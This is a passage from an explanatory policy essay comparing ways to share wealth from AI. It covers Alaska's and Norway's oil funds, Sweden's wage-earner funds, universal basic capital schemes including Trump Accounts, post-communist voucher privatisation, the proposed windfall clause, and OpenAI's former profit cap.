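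A $1,000 dividend costs Alaska $674 million, or about a sixth of that year's withdrawal. Governor Mike Dunleavy once proposed giving residents half of each withdrawal. The Peninsula Clarion's *Permanent fund earnings were record breaking but annual draws are average* reports an estimate that his plan would have left the state roughly $500 million short of what it needed for existing services.

Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, argues that cutting the dividend to fund the government hurts middle- and lower-income families. The figures support him. In 2026, a family of four received $9,800 less than the dividend formula would have given them, whether they earned $40,000 or $400,000. An income tax that raised the same sum would have taken much more from the richer family. But poorer families may also rely more on the services that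 the money pays for, so they don't necessarily lose overall.

Alaska's dividend varies with politics and oil prices as well as with the fund's profits. In 2022, when oil was expensive, legislators nearly approved $5,500 before settling on about $3,200 (Brooks, 2022, *After House balks at bigger figure, budget OK’d with $3,200 payout*). In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, which Sabbatini calls the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

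Future residents may lose out too. The principal keeps its purchasing power only if the legislature moves money into it from the earnings reserve. The legislature approved no such transfer for the 2026 financial year, when keeping up with inflation would have taken about $1.5 billion.

The dividend is very popular. In a 1999 advisory vote, nearly 84% of voters opposed letting the government spend some of the fund's earnings. That support has helped preserve the fund and some dividend for more than forty years, but it didn't stop legislators from paying a third of the amount set by their own formula. An American AI fund would face the same pressure if Congress decided each year how to use the payout, as it would under the Sanders bill.

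### What the dividend did to work

A common worry about giving everyone money is that people will work less. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) tested this with Alaskan data from 1977 to 2014.

Nearly every Alaskan receives the dividend, so the two economists could not compare recipients with non-recipients inside the state. They built a "synthetic Alaska", an average of other states weighted to resemble Alaska before the first payment in employment, age, sex, education and industries. For employment, they combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. If the dividend had made people give up their jobs, employment in the real Alaska should have fallen below that of the synthetic one after 1982.

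Over the 33 years to 2014, the share of people aged 16 and over who had a job averaged 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska than in the comparison. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher, so the result rules out a large fall in employment but not a moderate one. Jones and Marinescu also ran 1,836 comparisons that included other states and other starting years, in which no dividend had begun. About 94% of them produced a bigger difference than the real comparison did.

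Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points from 10.3% of the population, and by 3.5 points among married women. Some Alaskans may have used the dividend to cut their hours, while others who had no job may have taken a part-time one. The increase in part-time work is less certain than the finding about employment. When Jones and Marinescu used the same comparison states for both measures, the increase shrank to 1.1 points and could have been due to chance, while employment was 3.2 points higher.

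A study of lottery winners found that people work somewhat less when they receive unearned money. Its estimate implies that the dividend would reduce employment by 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that Alaskans also spend the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff, and calculate that this would raise employment by 1.0 point. The predicted net fall of 0.7 points is well inside their margin of error, so the data fit the explanation without proving it. Employment held up in industries that serve local customers and fell in those that sell to the rest of the world, as the explanation predicts, but the comparison states matched Alaska poorly on this measure.

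The payments were also small, averaging about $3,900 a year per household, which few people could live on. Jones and Marinescu think their result may still apply to larger payments, because the lottery study found little sign that the effect on work grows faster than the prize. But even if the effect grows only in proportion to the payment, a payment ten times as large would cut employment by 17 percentage points, before counting any jobs created by extra spending.

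In a 2024 article in *Poverty & Public Policy*, researchers estimated that the dividend had reduced the number of Alaskans below the poverty line by 20% to 40%. Economists had earlier found 14% more substance-abuse incidents on the day after the payment and 10% more over the next four weeks, along with 8% less property crime. Over a whole year, the changes in crime were small.

### Norway's fund

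Norway collects far more of its oil wealth than Alaska does. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns stakes in many oil and gas fields, and holds two-thirds of the energy company Equinor. The state puts its net income from all three into the Government Pension Fund Global, which received its first deposit in 1996. The fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026 (NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026)). That is $2.3 trillion, more than any other sovereign wealth fund holds (Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026)), and about $410,000 for each Norwegian.

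Norway's oil fund invests only abroad. If the government spent or invested all its oil money at home, it would push up Norwegian wages and prices, and other exporters would struggle to compete. Foreign assets also protect the country against a decline in its oil industry, since they can keep producing income when oil revenue falls.

The fund may hold at most 10% of the voting shares in any listed company, which stops it from controlling companies. It usually holds much less. On average, it owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, according to 东方财富网's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元 继续对大型科技股保持谨慎* (2026). According to the article's headline, the fund remains cautious about big technology shares.

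Norway's fund is cautious, but it is large enough to own a lot of the AI industry. Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet have been among its largest holdings in recent years. A 1.5% stake in Nvidia, the fund's average stake in a company, would have been worth $75 billion in October 2025, when Nvidia was worth $5 trillion. That is more than the value of the 5% stake that OpenAI discussed giving to the US government. Norway already invests in AI companies as Bostrom hopes foreign governments will.

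Under Norway's payout rule, the government should over time spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. It has estimated that return at 3% a year since 2017, down from 4%. It can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. Three per cent of the present fund is about $69 billion a year, or $12,300 per resident.

Norwegians receive this through the national budget, where it pays for public services that would otherwise require higher taxes. The rule is a political guideline that parliament could change at any time, but it has lasted a quarter of a century, probably in part because Norway kept its ordinary taxes. Alaska's legislators, by contrast, have so little other revenue that they have to choose between a dividend and basic services.

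A single quarter's results can look alarming, as when the value of Norway's fund fell by 670 billion kroner between July and September 2026. A stronger krone accounted for 472 billion of this, making foreign assets worth less in Norwegian money without changing what they can buy abroad (EconoTimes, *Norway’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return*, 2026). The investments themselves lost 278 billion, and the state added 80 billion. Bonds caused the investment loss, with a return of −3.5%, while shares gained 0.5% (The Jakarta Post, *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter*, 2026).

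### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden had no oil, and its unions wanted a share of profits that private companies were already making. The unions had long negotiated similar pay for similar work in every company. This raised wages at weak companies, but workers at the most profitable ones earned less than their employers could have paid, and shareholders kept the difference. The Swedish Trade Union Confederation (LO) asked its economist Rudolf Meidner to find a remedy.

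Meidner's group published its plan in 1975 and revised it in 1976. Every year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20% of their profit to funds that represented the workers. The companies would keep their cash and could still invest it. Workers would own the shares together, and nobody could sell an individual portion.

Dunmore, with its $300,000 profit and $3 million value, would owe $60,000 in shares, or two new shares for every 100 that already exist. If Dunmore stayed equally profitable, the number of shares would double in 35 years (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2), and the workers' funds would then own half the company. A company that earned 20% of its value each year would reach the same point in 18 years, while the Sanders bill would transfer half immediately.

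The Social Democrats, the party allied with LO, won the 1982 election and passed a much weaker law in November 1983.

| | Meidner's plan | The funds that operated from 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies paid | New shares worth 20% of profit | A cash tax of 20% on profit above an allowance |
| Other money | None | A rise of 0.2 percentage points in a pension contribution |
| How the funds got shares | Directly from the companies | By buying them on the stock market |
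| Limit on ownership | None | Less than 8% of the votes in a listed company for each of five funds |
| Duration | Permanent | New money planned only until 1990 |

The government appointed nine members to each fund's board, and at least five of them had to represent wage earners. Even if all five funds had bought as many shares as they could in the same company, together they would have held less than 40% of the votes.

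No worker received a dividend. The funds had to pay a target return into the state pension system, and by 1991 they were about 2.3 billion kronor short of the target. Sweden's National Audit Office calculated that their return since 1984 was about 5% lower than that of a stock-market index. It also estimated that the money would have grown more in bonds and similar assets. The timing was unlucky, because Swedish shares had fallen by 30% after inflation in 1990. All five funds lost slightly less than the market that year.

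Business owners opposed even the weaker version, which many saw as a first step towards socialism. Between 80,000 and 100,000 people marched against it in Stockholm on 4 October 1983, in one of the largest protests the Swedish right has ever organised. The government had little enthusiasm for the funds either, and a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a scornful poem about them at his desk in parliament.

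A centre-right government abolished the funds after winning the 1991 election. At the time, the funds held about 20 billion kronor and, together with two other state pension funds, owned about 6% of the Stockholm stock exchange, far less than the majority Meidner had wanted. Parliament put 6.5 billion kronor into venture capital for small and medium-sized companies, and intended to give ownership of the new investment companies to the firms that had paid the profits tax. About 10 billion went to research foundations, and the pension system kept some of the rest. The Social Democrats didn't bring the funds back when they returned to power in 1994.

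The Swedish funds had few defenders by then, partly because of their design. Workers couldn't see the funds' tiny contributions to pensions that the state had promised anyway, whereas Alaskans know how much their fund paid them last October.

It is hard to tell whether Sweden's funds reduced investment. Swedish companies invested heavily in the late 1980s, while the funds were buying shares, but the government had devalued the currency in 1982 and freed bank lending in 1985, both of which encouraged investment. The funds were also probably too small to have much effect. They bought existing shares on the market, which added to demand for shares even as the tax reduced companies' profits.

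The threat of Meidner's original plan may have mattered more. From 1975 until the 1983 law, Swedish owners had reason to fear that they would gradually lose their companies, which could have discouraged them from expanding. The Rausing family, which owned the packaging company Tetra Pak, left Sweden in the early 1980s. But high personal taxes were also driving rich families abroad, and two oil crises had hurt investment across Europe. Sweden never carried out a compulsory transfer of shares, so its history can't show how one would affect investment.

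### Why AI is not like oil

Alaska and Norway already owned or controlled their oil, as critics of the Sanders bill point out, whereas private investors built today's AI companies. Meidner's plan is the better comparison in this respect, because Sweden's companies were private too. His plan never became law, but Alaskans voted for their fund by almost two to one, perhaps because it didn't require shareholders to give up property.

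Oil also can't be moved to another country. Norway introduced a special tax on oil profits in 1975, after prices had soared and companies had already invested. The companies could protest, but they had to accept the tax if they wanted the oil. An AI company can copy its model to another country in hours, and its researchers can follow. But data centres take years to build, and the company would still need American chips and customers. The United States could therefore demand more from OpenAI than Indonesia could, but less than Norway demands from an oil company.

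An oil company may decide not to drill because taxes are high, but the state still has the oil and can offer it to another company. If investors refuse to fund a new AI model because they expect to lose half of it, however, there is no model to tax. The land, water and grid connections that data centres need may be the AI industry's closest equivalent to oil. Governments often control these resources and could charge more for them, though the resources are worth much less than the companies that use them.

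Alaska and Norway used their funds to invest oil revenue in thousands of assets, which made them less dependent on oil. That is why Alaskans could receive a dividend even after the oil price collapsed. A public fund that had to keep its AI shares would still depend on the AI industry. That could suit people who want insurance against losing their jobs to AI, but it would be a poor way to fund schools.

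Oil money also came into economies where people still had jobs. Alaskans could treat the dividend as a bonus, and most of those Jones and Marinescu studied kept working. Their experience doesn't show how people would live on a dividend if AI did most of the work.

The oil funds look generous partly because so few people share them. A 3% annual payout from Norway's $2.3 trillion fund would give each person about $200 a year if it were split among all Americans, and about $8 if it were split among everyone in the world.

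## Giving each person capital of their own

Alaskans own their fund only through the state, so legislators were able to pay them a third of the dividend set by the formula. Under universal basic capital, each person would hold an equal amount of income-producing assets, such as shares, in their own name. No legislature would have to approve their dividends every year, and they would still receive them if the companies they held shares in moved abroad, as Trammell and Ho point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026).

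In the village of ten where one woman owns all the shares, she receives 82% of the income once AI has cut the labour share to 20%. Suppose everyone, including her, gets an equal claim on half of the shares. She would then own 55% of all the shares and each neighbour 5%. Her portion of the income would fall to 46%, and each neighbour's would rise from 2% to 6%, the same as when wages made up 60% of the village's income. A state fund that held that half and paid out all its dividends equally would lead to the same incomes, but the state could stop paying.

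Personal ownership lets people keep capital they have already received if a government ends the programme, but does not protect future recipients. From 2003 the British government gave newborn children savings accounts called Child Trust Funds, which Le Grand, in *A Springboard for New Citizens*, calls the only universal capital grant that had been implemented. A new government abolished the programme in 2011. Children who already had accounts kept them, but those born later got none.

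In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels judge the British accounts a clear success in encouraging saving. The 6.3 million accounts were worth £9 billion in April 2023, and the government had contributed only £2 billion. But some of the other £7 billion is money that families paid in rather than investment profit, and parents with savings could add much more than parents without.

### Roemer's coupons

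*Equal Shares* (Havens Wright Center, 1994) describes the economist John Roemer's design for a stock market that the rich could not buy up. Each citizen would receive an equal number of coupons on reaching adulthood, and shares could be bought only with coupons. Shareholders would receive dividends and vote for at least some of a company's directors. They could exchange their shares for others at the market price in coupons, but they couldn't give them away or sell them for dollars. When they died, their shares and unspent coupons would go back to the state to be redistributed.

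Suppose Leila turns 18, receives 1,000 coupons and buys 100 shares in a chipmaker at 10 coupons each. If the price rises to 15, she can move 1,500 coupons into other companies, but she can't spend the gain in a shop. Only her dividends are paid in dollars. If she invests well, she may end up with more coupons than her neighbours, but she can't leave her coupons to her children.

Hahnel explains in *A Future for Socialism*, a hostile review, that to start such a system in an existing economy, the government would have to cancel everyone's present shares and issue identical portfolios. This would expropriate much more than the Sanders bill would. It would also cut companies off from their usual source of funds, because a company can't pay for a data centre with coupons. In Roemer's design the state converts coupons into money for companies, according to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's,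 and public banks lend them more. Officials would therefore have a large say in which AI companies could expand.

In *Roemer and Market Socialism*, Wonnell (1998) argues that the model would give companies, shareholders, officials and entrepreneurs perverse incentives. We can imagine one for an 80-year-old shareholder. She can't bequeath her shares, so she has little reason to own a company whose investments will pay off in 15 years. She would do better with one that sells its machines and pays out the proceeds as a dividend. If enough shareholders did this, they would turn the country's capital into cash after all.

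Roemer would also restrict capital movement across borders. Bactra Review's *A Future for Socialism* explains that this is mainly to stop citizens from cashing in their coupons indirectly, and only secondarily to keep foreign investors out. Either way, Sari in Jakarta could no longer freely buy the shares, so a coupon economy in the United States would be incompatible with open global investment.

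### Garman's supershares

In 2025, M. B. Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, proposed a less drastic plan. As Growiec and colleagues summarise it, large companies would have to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would give everyone the same number of "supershares". The fund would hold the companies' stock, as under the Sanders bill, but each person would own part of the fund. In *Citizen Capitalism*, Belinfanti proposes a similar fund that would rely on voluntary gifts from companies and individuals.

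Garman's most useful idea may be to adjust what a company owes according to its sales inside the country, as an answer to companies that threaten to leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States asks for 10% of a company's value multiplied by the American share of its sales. An AI company worth $1 trillion with 40% of its sales in the United States would owe 4% of its value, or $40 billion, and would owe the same if it moved its headquarters to Singapore.

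Other countries could use this formula too, which is not true of most plans for sharing ownership of AI. If Indonesia accounted for 1% of the same company's sales, it could ask for 0.1% of the stock, worth $1 billion. That would be less than $4 for each Indonesian, because the formula gives most to countries that already spend a lot on AI. Indonesia would also have to be willing to shut the company out if the company refused to hand over the stock, which would hurt Indonesian businesses that depended on its models.

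### Trump Accounts

The United States has begun giving children small investment accounts called Trump Accounts. Congress created them in 2025, and they opened to contributions on 4 July 2026. Any child under 18 with a valid Social Security number can have one. ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that parents had opened 10 million by October, when the Treasury opened another 60 million automatically.

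Most of these accounts started empty. According to the IRS's *Trump Accounts*, the government contributes $1,000 only for US citizens born from 2025 to 2028, and an adult has to request it even if the Treasury has already opened the account. In early December, Political Wire's *Millions Aren't Claiming Their Kids' Trump Accounts* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal estimate that 1.7 million children had received the money, about a quarter of those eligible. That left roughly five million eligible children who had not received it.

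Private gifts have met the same obstacle. The computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife, Susan, pledged $6.25 billion to children's accounts. In late November, Dell said families had yet to claim more than 90% of it, according to Primack's *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly* (2026). The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026), dated 1 December, announced a total that averages about $130 for each of 70 million accounts.

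The money has to stay in funds that track an index of mainly American companies, such as the S&P 500, until the end of the year in which a child turns 17. Under rules that the IRS (2026) proposed in August, the funds can't borrow to invest or charge more than 0.1% a year in fees. Such funds own Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so the children own part of the AI industry along with the rest of the American stock market.

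The accounts could widen the gap between rich and poor children. Relatives and employers can together contribute up to $5,000 a year, a limit that rises with living costs after 2027, according to an earlier IRS notice. If shares return 5% a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. A child whose family also contributes the maximum every year would have about $143,000, or 60 times as much. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings, so most families won't come close to the limit.

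Trump Accounts also miss the people AI is likely to put out of work first. A child born in 2025 can't withdraw the money until 2043, and today's adults get nothing. Larger grants for everyone would cost far more. Berggruen and Gardels report that advisers to the programme have discussed an interest-free loan instead. The owner would repay the $1,000 at 18 and keep the profit. At 7% growth a year, the account would reach $3,380, leaving $2,380 after repayment. But if share prices had fallen, the owner could owe more than the account was worth.

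### What happens if people sell

Growiec and colleagues write that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings of universal basic capital, or its effect on income inequality would collapse. They state this but don't derive it from their model. In the village, the effect would collapse if the neighbours sold their new shares to the woman who used to own everything.

| | Her shares | Her part of the income | A neighbour who kept the shares | A neighbour who sold | Gini coefficient for shares |
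|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before universal basic capital | 100% | 82% | none | none | 0.90 |
| Everyone has an equal claim on half | 55% | 46% | 6% | none | 0.45 |
| Five neighbours sell to her | 80% | 66% | 6% | 2% | 0.80 |
| All nine sell to her | 100% | 82% | none | 2% | 0.90 |

The table leaves out the money she paid. If the price was fair, the sellers have cash worth as much as the shares they gave up, and wealth in the village is as equal as it was the day before. They could put the cash into a bank or a business and keep earning from it. Inequality returns only if they sold too cheaply or spent the money, or if the shares later did much better than anyone expected. So the claim by Growiec and colleagues is too strong as a general rule, though it may be right about how people would behave.

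Trammell and Ho give two reasons why a government might still prefer to hand out capital that people can't easily sell. Some people would save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they are used to always being able to earn a living by working. Concentrated ownership could also give the richest people too much influence over politics. This second reason applies even if every seller is careful and gets a good price, because once all nine neighbours have sold, one person controls the village's economy.

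### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

In the early 1990s, several formerly communist countries gave their citizens claims on state companies. From October 1992, nearly every Russian, including children, could pay 25 roubles for a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. They could exchange it for shares, hand it to an investment fund or sell it. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, said one voucher would be worth two Volga cars. Vouchers traded for roughly $4 to $20 before the programme ended in mid-1994.

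Many Russians sold their vouchers because they needed the money. Prices had risen about 25-fold in 1992, which wiped out their savings, and employers were often months late in paying wages. Few people could tell what a share in a Siberian oil company might be worth. Others gave their vouchers to investment funds, many of which collapsed or vanished.

A ban on selling vouchers would not have kept Russian ownership equal, because the shares were never divided equally. Managers and workers could buy 51% of their own company's voting shares cheaply before outsiders could bid, and most companies chose this option. By 1994, insiders owned about two-thirds of the typical privatised company. Managers then bought shares from their workers, some of whom feared losing their jobs if they refused.

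Russia privatised its most valuable companies differently. In late 1995, little more than a year after the voucher programme ended, the government pledged large stakes in oil and metals companies to a few banks in return for loans. It didn't repay the loans, and the banks sold the stakes, often to the banks' own owners in auctions the banks ran. Ordinary Russians had never held these shares, so they could not have sold them. By 2003, about two dozen owners controlled roughly two-fifths of Russian industry.

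In Czechoslovakia, control became concentrated in investment funds even before people had shares to sell. For about 1,000 koruna, roughly a week's pay, any adult could buy 1,000 points and bid them for shares in state companies. Interest was low until Viktor Kožený, a businessman, set up the Harvard funds, which were unrelated to the university. They promised anyone who entrusted them with points ten times the purchase price after a year and a day. Competing funds made similar offers.

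About 8.5 million people took part in the first round in 1992, and they placed some 72% of their points with funds. A dozen or so groups of funds controlled more than half of all the points. Banks that the state still partly owned ran several of the largest.

Czech law did little to protect small investors, and the country had no separate securities regulator until 1998. Some fund managers sold assets cheaply to companies they secretly owned, which Czechs called tunnelling. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and a Prague court convicted him of fraud in his absence in 2010. An investor who took cash early could easily end up better off than one who kept shares in a fund that its managers later emptied.

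A ban on sales would have helped some Russians who sold their vouchers for a few dollars, but it would not have stopped managers from buying companies cheaply or stealing from funds. Honest managers and courts that protect small shareholders would probably have helped more. American index funds are much safer than the Harvard funds were, so an American scheme would face less risk of such abuse and more of the ordinary risk that people sell because they need money.

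The Czech Republic still has one of the most equal income distributions in Europe, even though most of its citizens got little lasting wealth from their points. They live mainly on wages, pensions and benefits. If AI eliminated most wages, losing the shares would matter much more.

### When the owner needs cash

Suppose Tanya loses her job at Dunmore when AI agents take over the bookkeeping. She has $20,000 in universal basic capital, which pays her $1,000 a year, and she needs $6,000 for rent while she looks for work. Selling $6,000 of her holding would reduce her future dividends by $300 a year. If a rule meant to protect her capital stops her from selling it or using it as security, she may have to borrow at 25% and pay $1,500 a year in interest, which is more than the capital earns.

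The strongest reason to let people sell is that a ban does most harm to those with no other savings, the people the programme is meant to help. Trammell and Ho add that people who received cash could still buy shares if they wanted the security, or spend the money on something they needed more.

A ban on sales is also hard to enforce. A lender could give Tanya $6,000 today in exchange for ten years of dividends, which is effectively a sale, so the government would have to outlaw such loans as well. Trammell and Ho compare such a rule with the American law that stops people from borrowing against their future Social Security pensions, and note that a basic income might need the same restriction.

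Many savings schemes allow withdrawals but discourage them. PLANADVISER's *IRS, Treasury Explain How to Open Trump Accounts* explains that a Trump Account allows almost no withdrawals until the year its owner turns 18. After that, it generally follows the rules for a traditional American retirement account, according to PLANSPONSOR's *IRS Proposes Rules for ‘Trump Accounts’*. The owner can take money out for any purpose, but usually owes income tax, plus a 10% penalty before age 59½, with exceptions for costs such as university fees. If Tanya's capital followed these rules, she would lose at least $600 of her $6,000. That is better than the loan, but the rules charge people most when they can least afford it. An exemption for people who have lost their jobs would be fairer.

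Australia and Singapore lock up savings for longer. Since contributions became compulsory in 1992, Australian workers and their employers have built up nearly $4.2 trillion in retirement funds, more than the country produces in a year. Berggruen and Gardels write that people in Singapore can use their savings after 55. These schemes suggest that people will accept long restrictions on their capital. But the contributions come from wages, so the schemes would shrink if AI reduced what people earn.

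Another compromise would let Tanya sell only to the public fund, at the market price. She would get her cash, no private buyer could accumulate other people's holdings, and the fund could give her shares to someone who has just turned 18. Roemer's rule that holdings return to the state at death would supply more shares. Each generation would then start with capital even if its parents had sold theirs, whereas Russians born after the vouchers went out received none. The fund would need a large cash reserve, because in a recession thousands of people like Tanya might sell when the fund's own shares had lost much of their value.

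## Company pledges to give away extreme profits

A windfall clause is a company's binding promise, made in advance, to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. Unlike the plans described so far, it does not move shares to new owners. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the idea at Oxford University in *The Windfall Clause*, with OpenAI among their funders. They designed it for the unlikely case that a single company's yearly profit exceeds 1% of the world's economic output. They found no company in history that had earned so much, and they were not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

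### The schedule of donations

The size of the donation depends on the company's profit before tax as a share of world output. An ordinary profit in a much larger economy therefore doesn't count as a windfall. The illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

| Part of the profit, measured against world output | Portion the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
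| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total would be $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Divided among ten billion people, that is about $49 each.

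World output today is roughly $120 trillion, so a company would enter the 20% bracket only once its yearly profit passed $1.2 trillion, about what investors thought OpenAI was worth in November 2026. With a profit of exactly $1.2 trillion, it would owe $10.8 billion, or $1.30 for each person in the world. With twice that profit, it would owe $251 billion, or $31 per person.

The schedule would also raise little money if several companies shared the market. Five companies that each earned 0.9% of today's world output would together owe $48 billion, while one company with the same combined profit would owe $851 billion. The schedule was designed with a single dominant company in mind, but today's industry looks more like the group of five. Competition might pass some of the gains on to customers, but the five companies' owners could still become very rich while the companies owed little.

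### Why a company might sign early

Promising to give away profits costs a company little if those profits will probably never arrive. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion every year forever. Using a 10% annual discount rate, they estimate the cost of signing at $649 million. Their formula subtracts 10% for each year of waiting, whereas the usual method divides by 1.1 for each year and gives about $1.1 billion. Either sum is small compared with a chance at trillions. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million in that year alone.

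In return, the company would get goodwill from the day it signed. It might recruit more easily, and governments might be slower to tax or seize a company whose success would benefit their own citizens. A loose precedent dates from 1946. A Belgian company that had made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb feared criticism and nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

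The clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, the body that receives the money. The main legal difficulty is that directors must act in the company's interest. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, let directors make reasonable donations and use the 10% limit on tax deductions as a guide to what is reasonable. A company with very large windfall profits would have to give more than that. But "The Windfall Clause" argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing, as it would judge share options. In 2005, when Facebook was a small company, it gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5 billion. That would have been absurd pay if anyone had known the outcome in advance. Shareholders would also have only about three years from the signing to challenge the clause.

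This argument weakens as the windfall gets closer. If the same payments were ten years away instead of 41, and the chance of owing them were 10% instead of 1%, signing would cost about $207 billion by the usual method. Directors could hardly defend that as a cheap way to buy goodwill. For this reason, the paper describes the project as time-sensitive.

### Enforcement, evasion and investors

A company that owed the money would by definition be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could exhaust the distributor in court, or bribe or threaten the people enforcing the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and making the company pay the distributor's lawyers. They also suggest that the distributor could own part of the company and have access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They accept that none of this would be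 enough if the rule of law broke down.

Proponents of the clause have better answers to the worry that companies will move their profits. The contract can count the profits of every subsidiary. The clause would also create a debt, and a company can't lawfully pay out all its assets as dividends before it has provided for its debts. If the company sold its AI to one that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit, so the distributor would still get its share.

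But all of these answers only work if the gains show up as profit. A company that spends its revenue on chips and research as fast as it comes in may report little profit for years while its share price soars. Basing the donation on the company's stock-market value would solve this, though the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. Staff could also leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and start a new company that isn't bound by the contract.

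Investors may prefer companies that haven't signed the pledge, since those companies can offer them all of the profit. To address this, the paper proposes that the company pay the distributor in shares, while new investors receive preferred shares with an earlier claim on the windfall. That would protect fundraising by putting new investors ahead of the public. The pledge would therefore be worth less as a company needed to raise more money, and AI companies have to raise a great deal.

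### Who would hand out the money

Nobody has agreed on who should distribute a windfall or how. O’Keefe and colleagues sketch three possibilities:

- a fund whose experts, from many countries, pay for the projects that improve lives most per dollar, and may not approve grants that mainly benefit their own country;
- a Windfall Trust, with every living person as an equal beneficiary;
- a group of specialist teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, under a board on which governments, AI companies and elected representatives might sit.

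An equal payment is the simplest option to explain, and it would include Budi, whom the American funds leave out. The authors doubt that it should be the only use of the money, because the charity evaluator GiveWell found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. A fund that followed such evidence would spend mostly in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might object to getting nothing. The authors would guard against seizure by setting up several trusts in different countries and cutting off any that a government captured.

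The second sketch has become an organisation, but not yet a fund. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund in which everyone born on Earth would own a share and the most vulnerable would be paid first. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, began turning the project into a separate nonprofit in late 2024. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* gave an early estimate of one year for a prototype and more than five years for something more sophisticated.

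The trust now works mainly on policy. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of its chief executive, describes a "policy accelerator" that helps governments and institutions prepare for lost jobs, concentrated wealth and shrinking tax revenue. The trust has also compiled an atlas of policy ideas, from retraining to universal basic capital, according to IFOW's *Windfall Policy Atlas*. This is a sensible use of a small organisation's time while there is no windfall to distribute. But arranging to identify and pay billions of people would take years, and there might not be that much time if a windfall came suddenly.

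In late 2024 the Future of Life Institute still called the windfall clause a proposed mechanism. No leading AI company appears to have signed one by early December 2026.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

Of the promises that leading companies have tested, OpenAI's is the most similar to a pledge to give away extreme profits. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a company in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars for computing. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion (OpenAI, 2019). It expected to set lower limits for later investors. Everything above the limits would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI expected that to be most of the value if it succeeded.

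The promise was looser than the phrase "capped-profit company" suggested. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor. An online post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 600 times after ten years. An investment below its cap would reach it only by growing more than 20% a year.

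On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

How much the foundation gave up depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take $500 billion in total (an invented figure) before the nonprofit received anything.

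| Total that OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the foundation receives more under the new arrangement if OpenAI pays out less than about $676 billion, and far less if it pays out trillions. The nonprofit gave up most of an extreme windfall in exchange for a larger share of a moderate success, even though the cap was created because an extreme windfall was possible.

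Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. OpenAI points to the foundation's warrant, a right to obtain more shares later, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or almost 17% a year. The warrant restores some of the foundation's claim on an extreme success, but OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant", so outsiders can't tell how much the foundation would receive.

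SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had promised OpenAI $30 billion but could have cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept its old structure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. This is close to the objection that investors will avoid companies bound by a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues worried a good deal that a company might grow too powerful to sue after the windfall arrives, but OpenAI dropped its cap years before that stage, while it still had to attract investors.

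OpenAI could remove its profit caps partly because it had not promised the excess profits to anyone independent. The nonprofit that was supposed to receive them also controlled the company, and OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might update the arrangement. A windfall clause signed with an outside distributor would be harder to cancel because the distributor would have to agree. But a distributor might accept a smaller claim if it believed the company would otherwise run out of money.

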